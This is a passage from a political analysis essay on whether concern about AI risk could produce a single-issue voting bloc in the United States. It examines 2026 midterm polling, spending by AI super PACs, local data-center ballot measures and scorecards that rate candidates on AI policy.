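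Other politicians have little reason to worry about the Council. A senator who votes against a treaty may lose some donations, but the Council has no bloc of voters to turn against him and no advertising budget to attack him with. It can help a friendly challenger, as it helped McGovern, and it once boasted that it had helped defeat several "arch-reactionaries". But it spreads its support across dozens of candidates, most of whom already tend to agree with it. By Chamon and Kaplan's reasoning, it gives up most of the influence it could get by threatening to fund opponents.

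Hardly anyone campaigns against the Council, which has probably helped it last. AIPAC's spending, by contrast, became a reason to vote against the candidates it supported. The Council is also cheap to run, with total revenue of about $328,000 in 2024, so it can survive long periods when few people are thinking about nuclear war. The Council says national attention has shifted away from nuclear weapons.

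That shift has continued even as the treaties have disappeared. In June 2025 the Arms Control Association's *A New Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* warned that New START would soon expire and that no talks on reductions were under way. The treaty lapsed in February 2026, leaving no limits on the two largest arsenals. The Council issued a statement, and its director, the former congressman John Tierney, signed a joint letter about preventing a new arms race. The Council also condemned President Trump's attack on Iran that month and later opposed more money for the war.

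The Council has sometimes gained new supporters through old friendships, without a crisis. In 1973 it wrote to the people on the mailing list from McGovern's failed presidential campaign. By that autumn its number of supporters had more than doubled, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Washington Bulletin* (1973).

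## How many people would vote on AI risk?

In February 1962, Szilard knew that about 400 people had pledged to vote and give money over nuclear war. Most of the evidence on AI comes from polls, and those on the November 2026 midterms seemed to contradict one another. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers (the warehouses of computers that run it) a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%.

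These questions differ in form, and neither was about AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. They also didn't measure whether anyone had voted against their own party.

### Why one poll found 56% and another 1%

The table compares seven polls. Cygnal's figure comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and Navigator's comes from *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026). The AP-NORC and Gallup figures come from *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the rest come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

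| Poll (2026) | What people said about the issue | AI or data centers | Other issues in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | A crucial or major factor in their vote | AI and data centers, 56% | Corruption 90%, cost of living 89% |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues in their vote | AI, 35% | Economy 85% |
| Gallup, October | Extremely important to their vote | Data-center construction, 30% | Iran 47% |
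| AP Voter Poll, November | Crucial to their vote | AI data centers, about 25% | Corruption and cost of living well ahead |
| Navigator, September | A priority for the president and Congress | AI, 16% | Cost of living 60% |
| TrueDot, October | The most important issue in their vote | Data centers, 3% | 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI, 1% | Last on the list |

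The highest figures come from polls that let people rate each issue separately. In NBC's exit poll, 74% also called the war in Iran a crucial or major factor, and 73% said the same of immigration enforcement. The figures for these two issues, corruption, the cost of living and AI add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five a crucial or major factor. Pew used a similar format in October and found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

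Ratings partly reflect how worked up people are in general. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in Gallup's October results. But when people can pick only one issue, a voter who cares a great deal about AI but slightly more about grocery prices isn't counted as caring about AI.

Some of the disagreement between the polls disappears when the same answer options are compared. NBC's 56% combines the 23% who said "crucial" and the 33% who said "major". In the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about a quarter also said "crucial". When NBC asked in October for the most important issue facing the country, only 3% named AI data centers, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). TrueDot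 found the same share.

TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. Of everyone in that second half, only 33% said that data centers had influenced them. OpenAI, which needs data centers, paid for the survey, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. Many people will apparently say that an issue influenced their vote unless the pollster makes it easy to say that it didn't.

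Even voters who call an issue "crucial" may not change sides over it. In CBS's exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that these voters mostly chose Republicans. They may not have needed to switch, since many Republican candidates had turned against data centers too, so their votes don't show how many would have left their party over the issue.

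### Bills, jobs and catastrophe

Voters who name AI as an important issue may be thinking about their electricity bills. In Navigator's September survey, people's main concerns about data centers were higher utility costs (44%) and water use (38%). When TrueDot asked people for their single biggest worry about data centers, 23% chose electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI itself, which could include anything from job losses to chatbots that give children bad advice.

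Other polls are about work. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, thought voters were angry about a world that seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control, more than about any one thing AI was doing.

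Fewer poll questions mention catastrophe. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 58% of Americans agreed that AI could put the future of humankind at risk. In September 2026, 86% told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Both figures measure which side people take, and people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. Cygnal's respondents also wanted a crackdown on AI companies, as well as on health insurers and drug makers, although almost none of them had based their vote on AI.

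### Does the threat of extinction move people?

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing participants were to act on each one. On the index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

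This is better evidence than an ordinary poll because it included a real action, but signing a petition is much easier than voting against your usual party. The participants were British, and they had just been reading about AI. The trial also measured average effects, while a voting bloc depends on a few unusual readers. A message about extinction could have no effect on 98% of readers and persuade the other 2% to change their vote. It would do badly in the trial even if it were the best way to recruit single-issue voters.

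Some canvassers have had a much warmer response. One experienced volunteer worked about five shifts for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored an AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. About 90% of the voters who stopped to talk were willing to have a full conversation about AI, including the idea that people could lose control of it. The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or left contact details, and the volunteer judged that the voter had become at least 15% more likely to support Bores.

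That judgement came from someone who wanted Bores to win, and there was no comparison with voters who had heard about rent or health care instead. People who stop to talk on the street in Manhattan are also not typical Americans. They may have taken "losing control" to mean that companies and governments, rather than ordinary people, would control AI, which is a different fear from AI escaping human control. A campaign could test this cheaply by randomly assigning a canvassing script to each street, then polling residents a few weeks later.

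### Better ways to count

An open-ended question asks people to name the most important problem in their own words, without a list that might prompt them to choose AI. Napolitan News (2026) put such a question to 2,000 registered voters in May 2026. Republicans and Democrats both most often named the economy (32% and 33%), followed by Iran and foreign policy (26% and 21%). The third most common answer was immigration among Republicans and politics itself among Democrats (14% each). This format is good at detecting whether an issue is on people's minds, but it doesn't measure what they would give up for it.

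Researchers can measure this by making people choose between their party and their views on AI. Suppose they show 1,000 Democrats a Democratic candidate and a Republican who both support compulsory safety tests for AI, and 3% choose the Republican. They show another 1,000 Democrats the same pair, except that the Democratic candidate now opposes the tests, and 5% choose the Republican. The candidate's position on AI has moved a net 2% of Democrats across party lines. Researchers could also vary the policy to compare safety tests with limits on data centers or rules for children's chatbots.

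With groups of 1,000, however, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.7 points. Distinguishing a shift of 0.2 points from chance would require about 60,000 people per group. In a small survey, respondents who click at random could easily outnumber the single-issue voters. The choice is also hypothetical, and a description with only a few facts makes AI more prominent than it would be in a real campaign.

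Counting people who have already given time or money to the cause avoids some of these problems. Researchers could count dues-paying members, regular volunteers and donors, especially those who give to candidates of both parties because of the candidates' positions on AI. Federal records name anyone who gives a campaign more than $200. Researchers could also count protesters. PauseAI, which campaigns against the development of dangerous AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. These counts miss people who would vote on AI risk but never join anything, and such people should exist if Olson's argument about small sacrifices is right.

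### A rough estimate

An AI-risk voter is someone who would choose a candidate based on their position on AI risk, even if that meant voting against their own party. The estimate starts with the share of voters who give AI a lot of weight, then narrows to those mainly worried about catastrophe, and finally to those who would actually cross party lines. The table assumes 120 million voters, about as many as in the 2018 midterms, spread evenly over 435 House districts.

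| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weighs heavily in their vote | 1% | 3% | 16% |
| Of these, mainly worried about catastrophe | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Of these, would vote against their party over it | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of all voters | 0.005% | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Number of voters | 6,000 | 72,000 | 864,000 |
| Average per House district | 14 | 166 | 1,986 |

The first row uses the figures from Cygnal, TrueDot and Navigator. In the second row, 15% is TrueDot's figure for people whose main worry about data centers was harm from AI, which is probably too high because it includes every kind of harm. In the third row, 30% is Gallup's 2017 figure for single-issue voting among gun owners. The other figures in the second and third rows are guesses.

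The high estimate is more than 100 times the low one, so the table can rule out some possibilities but can't give a precise number. It suggests that AI-risk voters are well under 1% of the electorate. The true share could be higher if people who fear catastrophe are much more willing than others to switch parties, which seems plausible for someone who thinks their children's lives are at stake. It could be lower because the calculation assumes that voters know where the candidates stand and that the candidates disagree.

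If all the AI-risk voters in a district switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 1.4 points in the high case, which could decide a close race, and by 0.1 points in the middle case, which would matter only in a near tie. These voters would have more influence if they were clustered, but if they live mainly around San Francisco, Seattle and Boston, they are mostly in safe Democratic seats and would have more influence in primaries than in general elections.

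Politicians' beliefs about how many people would vote on AI risk matter as much as the true number. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

### Why a bloc might not form

People worried about AI catastrophe have little else in common. Gun owners, by contrast, went to ranges and read the same magazine, and the Anti-Saloon League's supporters met every Sunday. Many Americans use AI regularly, including 55% of respondents in Navigator's survey who used AI tools at least once a week, but they might not welcome a law that slowed improvements to those tools.

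Olson's problem also applies in an extreme form. If a safety law prevents a catastrophe, everyone on Earth benefits, including people who did nothing to get the law passed. No member could point to the disaster the law prevented. An AI catastrophe meets only one of Arnold's conditions for public attention. Its effects would be large, but most people don't expect it next month or think of it as a threat to their town in particular.

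Concern about catastrophe may not be rising. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. A drop that steep could partly reflect a change in the questions or the people surveyed, but it is still a reason not to assume that fear of catastrophe will grow along with anger about data centers.

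### Why one might

Opinion on AI in general has moved unusually fast. The table shows how Navigator's figures changed in nine months.

| Share of Americans who | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name AI as a policy priority | 7% | 16% |
| View AI unfavourably | 41% | 51% |
| Oppose a data center in their community | 32% | 58% |

Support also crosses party lines. In CBS's exit poll, most Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed a local data center. Many of Navigator's respondents didn't trust either party to handle AI. This helps a new bloc because voters who haven't yet tied the issue to a party can credibly threaten to vote against either one.

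The advantage may not last. In Navigator's survey, 59% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 viewed AI unfavourably, compared with 44% of Trump's voters. LCV's scores also began with a modest gap between the parties, which later widened. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) attributes much of the recent rise in concern about AI's environmental effects to Democrats. A Politico poll described in *What do people know about data centers* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) found that views of data centers swing when people hear that a project is associated with Trump. After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power published an exit poll giving Democrats a 21-point lead on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Climate Power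 wants Democrats to campaign on such issues, so it had a reason to publicise that result.

### Who could form the core?

A bloc needs a group that already meets, trusts its leaders and has a reason to stay active between elections, but that group can be a minority of the people who worry about AI.

Neighbours of data centers have come closest to behaving like a single-issue voting bloc. In Festus, Missouri, a city of about 12,000 where a developer planned a $6 billion data center, residents informed voters, drove neighbours to the polls and campaigned at polling places, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. People expect a new data center to affect them soon and close to home, unlike an AI catastrophe. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that 48% of Americans strongly opposed a data center in their area in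 May 2026. But residents may lose their reason to organise once the developer leaves or the data center opens.

Bereaved parents could supply the moral standing that MADD's founders had. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and Matthew Raine and his wife sued OpenAI after the death of their 16-year-old. Garcia and Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended chats, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. But there are far fewer such parents than there were families bereaved by drunk drivers, so local chapters would need other members.

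Workers have unions, which already collect dues, endorse candidates and bring members to the polls. Mamo heard a lot of fear about AI from younger union members in Michigan, some of whom were taking on debt to learn skills that AI might replace. Churches have the weekly meetings that made the Anti-Saloon League possible. Catholics also have a reason to discuss AI, because Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly in response to the challenge AI posed to human dignity and labour. But American Catholics are divided between the parties and would need persuading to vote together on AI.

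Technical staff understand the danger best, and they are more promising as donors than as voters. If 5,000 engineers earning $300,000 each gave 2% of their income, as Szilard asked of his supporters, they would raise $30 million a year. But many of them earn that money by building AI, and some may fear for their jobs more than for humanity, like the programmers at Stanford whom the law professor Nathaniel Persily described after the election.

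### From one harm to another

Adding these groups together makes sense only if people drawn in by one harm would vote on another. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is somewhat encouraging, since it suggests the two concerns don't compete. But worrying about two harms is easier than voting on both, and the experiments don't show that worry about data centers leads to worry about catastrophe.

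A British case suggests that concern about a narrow harm can at least lead to a broad law. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned against the harmful material Instagram had shown her. The debate gradually moved from particular posts to the design of the platforms, and the Online Safety Act of 2023 regulated much more than content about self-harm. Campaigners and legislators did most of the broadening, so voters didn't have to start basing their votes on platform design.

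The Anti-Saloon League's supporters also had very different reasons for wanting to ban alcohol. An equivalent demand for AI would give each group what it wants. A pause in building data centers would please people who live near them and might also slow the development of dangerous systems. Independent safety tests could cover both the risks of children's chatbots and loss of control over AI. Neither would do much for workers whose employers want to replace them with models that pass those tests.

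Politicians can also win over part of such a coalition without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, a candidate might satisfy many neighbours by promising that data center developers will pay for their own electricity. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. Some of those people might not be satisfied without a greater say over AI in general. Researchers could test this by asking opponents of data centers to choose between a candidate who would block both the local project and safety tests and one who would allow both.

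## What did the 2026 US elections show about AI as a voting issue?

In 2026, for the first time, rival groups spent tens of millions of dollars to reward and punish candidates for Congress over AI. The best-funded was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife were also among its main donors.

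Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave money on condition that it not go towards elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million.

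Both networks back Democrats and Republicans. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked candidates over AI policy or their ties to industry money. Teachers' unions and AI workers fund Guardrails Alliance, and Democratic strategists run Tomorrow Together.

### Two sponsors of the same law

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator whose canvassers had found voters so willing to talk about AI. He was running for an open House seat in Manhattan that Democrats were sure to hold, so the June primary would effectively decide the winner. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. From January 2027, the law will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

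Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Three other AI PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting him, about $15 million of it from Public First, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. City & State (2026) reported on election night that Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, with John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg third on 11%.

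Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin credited the backlash against the attacks with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. The attacks surely made Bores better known, but his supporters outspent his opponents in the AI industry by more than two to one, and he had strong union backing. Nobody can say how much each contributed to his rise. At the least, $8 million in attacks did not stop a little-known candidate from becoming a serious contender.

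Bores's defeat is also poor evidence that supporting AI regulation loses votes. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and used his victory speech to tell both companies he would not take his cues from them. His advantages included $10 million from Michael Bloomberg and endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. The candidates' views on Israel were also a key focus of the race, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

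Bores and Lasher had similar positions on AI, so a Manhattan voter concerned about AI risk could choose Lasher for some other reason without giving up much on AI. Bores would have won if just over 2% of the voters had switched to him from Lasher, but single-issue voters had little reason to switch. Since the race was a primary, nobody had to cross party lines either.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the PACs were partly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect an attack if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to expect help. The result muddled these signals because Lasher had supported the same law without becoming a target. A cautious legislator might conclude that voting for AI regulation is safe but becoming its best-known sponsor is risky.

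Both networks had better records in other primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer, 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. But backing likely winners inflates such records, as it did the NRA's. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for Leading the Future, won all 74 of the 2026 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

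### November's winners and losers

The table shows the main general-election results in Gage's count from 6 November. It leaves out most of the safe seats won by candidates Leading the Future backed.

| Group and whom it supported or opposed | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats supported | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
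| Public First, Republicans supported | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Leading the Future, candidates supported | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Tomorrow Together, candidates opposed | None | Jon Husted (Ohio, Senate), Roger Marshall (Kansas, Senate) and four House Republicans |
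| Guardrails Alliance, candidates opposed | None | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (California) |

The two attacking groups' eleven defeats involved ten people, because both groups opposed Husted. Nine were Republicans and one, Gomez, was a Democrat.

Sources also disagree about how many of Leading the Future's losses were in competitive races. Gage counts three, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the network had spent $509,000 to help Buckhout win her primary in North Carolina. In Montana it spent $590,428 supporting Flint, which was small compared with spending in the Bores race. It committed much more to South Carolina, where the loss was painful because the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, had campaigned against "Data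 Center Darline".

### Why the spending totals differ

News reports gave totals from $43 million to $250 million, mostly because they counted different groups at different times.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs in congressional races, by midsummer |
| $59.2 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, by late October |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, including the attacking groups, by 6 November |
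| $79 million | A second tracker's count of AI super PACs, by 3 November |
| $250 million | The same $79 million plus about $170 million from cryptocurrency PACs |

WYSU (2026) took the first figure from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. The second is the sum of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries and the $8.5 million they had spent on the general election, both reported in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Gage took the third from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI. The last two come from White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). The $79 million total is three days older than the $72.3 million total but higher, so the trackers must classify or record some spending differently.

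These totals cover only spending for or against federal candidates. Leading the Future had about $100 million at its launch and just over $20 million at the end, but much of the difference does not appear in the totals. Money raised is a separate measure, and adding it to spending would count the same dollars twice.

White found that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The Democratic share was larger because about $27 million went into the Bores primary, where every candidate was a Democrat. Without that race, slightly more of the money would have helped Republicans.

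### Would the same candidates have lost anyway?

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and took the Senate. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The table of results names or counts 21 candidates. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, without knowing anything about AI, would have been right for 19 of them. The exceptions are Ricketts, who held Nebraska for the Republicans, and Gomez.

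All four of the Democrats Public First backed in these races won, and four of its five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had decided the races, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. Public First backed candidates from both parties so that neither party alone would become identified with AI safety, but in a bad year for Republicans, many of its Republican candidates were bound to lose.

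The attacking groups may still have affected a few results. On the morning after the election, White listed the races involving Flint, Feely and Gomez as too close to call. The groups could have decided any of these races with a small effect on the vote, but so could anyone else who campaigned there. Gomez's defeat is the most interesting of the eleven because the Democratic wave does not explain it, but one race is weak evidence.

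A better test would compare each target with other Republicans on the same ballot. Governor Herrick, for example, lost in 1905 while the rest of his ticket won. If Husted ran well behind the other Republicans where the AI advertisements appeared, and only slightly behind them elsewhere, the attacks probably lost him votes.

The two large networks that spent money on AI largely avoided the subject in their advertisements, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), so many voters never heard about AI from them. AIPAC's super PAC similarly seldom mentioned Israel. The networks' campaigns could reward or punish a candidate, but they could not show whether people would base their votes on AI.

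Candidates were more willing to talk about AI. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns presumably thought these messages would win votes. But the committee concentrated on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data-center developers, and voters angry about the tax breaks may never have thought about humans losing control of AI.

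Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping to fuel the Democratic victories. Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The results fit Hashim's view better, since Republicans lost in many places and for many other reasons. Anger over data centers could still have added a little to the swing everywhere.

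Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if there are few of them. The Anti-Saloon League worked this way, and AI safety groups now have several of the things it had, including money, named targets and plenty of publicity. But nobody has shown that people crossed party lines over AI risk, and the exit polls had no question about it.

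### Forty of 41 ballot measures

Voters made their opinion of data centers much clearer when they could vote on them directly. The industry lost 40 of 41 local measures, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Some places voted for bans or moratoria. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating limits on companies that seek tax breaks for very large data centers.

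A Republican could vote this way and still support every Republican on the ballot, as with California's coastal measure in 1972. The places that voted were also atypical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already feel strongly enough to organise. The 40 victories are good evidence of broad local opposition, but they do not measure how many people would vote against a politician over the issue.

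In Utah's Republican primaries in June, Karianne Lisonbee challenged Representative Blake Moore and tried to make a huge proposed data center, the Stratos project, a central issue. Moore won without opposing the project outright, though he said local people should have a say over water and other resources.

The measures could affect AI risk even if few people voted with that risk in mind. A single town's ban may only move a data center to the next county, but many bans could slow construction overall. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-center capacity.

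### What politicians changed

Politicians had begun to adjust to AI as a voting issue before the November elections. By September, likely Democratic candidates for president were competing to respond to the dangers of AI while President Trump dismissed them, according to the Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026). Sledge told The Intercept that general election candidates were each trying to appear more in favour of AI safety and regulation than their opponents. Some went much further, including Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat and wanted a new cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence.

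Republicans also campaigned against AI companies and data centers, though less uniformly. A super PAC that Trump backed attacked Democrats for their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia spoke out against the industry's super PACs and won his race for the state Senate in June.

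The industry also became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. After Bores lost, Leading the Future said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". That sounds closer to its opponents' position than to its founders' demand for light regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

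Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had said his party would bring AI executives before Congress if it won the House. Some Democrats then mentioned AI in their victory speeches. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring testing of the most powerful models. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump will then have to sign the bill.

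So far these are mostly promises and changes of emphasis, and alarming news about AI may have prompted them as much as fear of voters did. Several of the politicians involved, including Bores, Lasher and Fiefia, had supported regulation before the super PACs started spending. Roll-call votes on a testing law would be better evidence, especially if Republicans who had opposed regulation voted for it. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, so it may still run advertisements against anyone who votes for such a law.

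## How could candidates be rated and asked for pledges on AI safety?

By the 2026 midterms, Congress had not voted on a law requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI models. Senators from both parties had been discussing a safety bill, but Everett and Gold reported in late September that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce one before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Anyone rating politicians on AI risk therefore has far fewer votes to use than LCV, which counted 32 House votes in 2025. Several people have produced ratings anyway, using campaign websites, speeches, questionnaires and bills that never reached a vote.

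### What existing ratings measure

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, published its *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) before the 2024 presidential election. For the 2026 midterms, the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, wrote a voter guide. The consulting firm Penta scored candidates in *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on the magazine's scorecard of Congress. After the midterms, Amram announced airiskrecord.org in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026). The site grades members of Congress on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

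| Rating | Whom it covers | Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 30 candidates for president, vice-president and Senate | Campaign websites | Whether the candidate has any specific AI proposal |
| Center for Humane Technology | Any candidate a voter can question | Answers to five questions | Whether the candidate understands AI's harms and has solutions |
| Penta | 161 candidates in six states' primaries | Stated positions, public record and priorities | Support for regulation, from −100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI") |
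| Newsweek | Every sitting member of Congress | Votes, sponsored bills and statements | Enthusiasm for AI, from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), in five categories |
| Amram | Members of the next Congress | Public statements | How seriously the member takes catastrophic risk |

CAIP gave a red light to a candidate's website that didn't mention AI, yellow to one that mentioned it without a proposal, and green to one with a proposal of any kind. A candidate who promised to repeal every AI safety rule would have got the same green as one who promised to require safety tests. This scale was reasonable in 2024, when CAIP mainly wanted candidates to take a position, but it can't help a voter choose between two candidates who have both taken one.

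The Center for Humane Technology has voters grade candidates' answers to five questions by colour. Green means the candidate understands the problem and has workable solutions, and red means the candidate dismisses it. The questions cover communities' say over AI, regulation in general, jobs, companies' liability and children's chatbots, so a candidate could get five greens without ever having thought about people losing control of AI.

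Penta's single scale from −100 to +100 could give similar scores to candidates with opposite positions. A candidate who wants to ban data centers and leave AI models untested could score near zero, and so could one who wants the opposite.

Only Amram's grades are about AI risk itself. By Amram's count, 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress have an A or a B. Forty-two senators are too few to pass a safety law but enough to block a bill abolishing state safety laws, since most bills need 60 votes. We can't tell from the grades whether they would, because a senator can fear catastrophe and still think one national law would prevent it better than 50 state ones.

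The ratings also differ on how partisan the issue is. Democrats averaged −31 on Penta's scale and Republicans +34. Newsweek found the parties' averages close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Penta drew its sample heavily from California, which may explain some of the difference. But the results also depend on what each rating counts, so a group could make AI look more or less partisan by choosing what to include.

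Newsweek used its scores to argue that enthusiasm for AI was an electoral risk, since 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common boosters were among Republicans who kept their seats. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members and classified nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive. If Newsweek's boosters were about as common, we would expect 10 or 11 among any 15 Republicans, so 13 is not very surprising.

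### Votes, bills or words

A recorded vote is usually the best evidence of what a politician will do, but Congress often combines AI policy with other matters in the same bill. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a large energy bill. One provision would make data centers pay for the power and grid improvements they need. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists 23 Democrats, one Republican and the independent Bernie Sanders as voting no.

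Two of those Democrats, Tammy Baldwin and Jeff Merkley, said they supported making data centers pay but objected to other parts of the bill, such as weaker protections for water. A scorecard that counted this vote would put Sanders on the industry's side, even though he had sponsored a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers. Chris Van Hollen, who also voted no, has an A from Amram.

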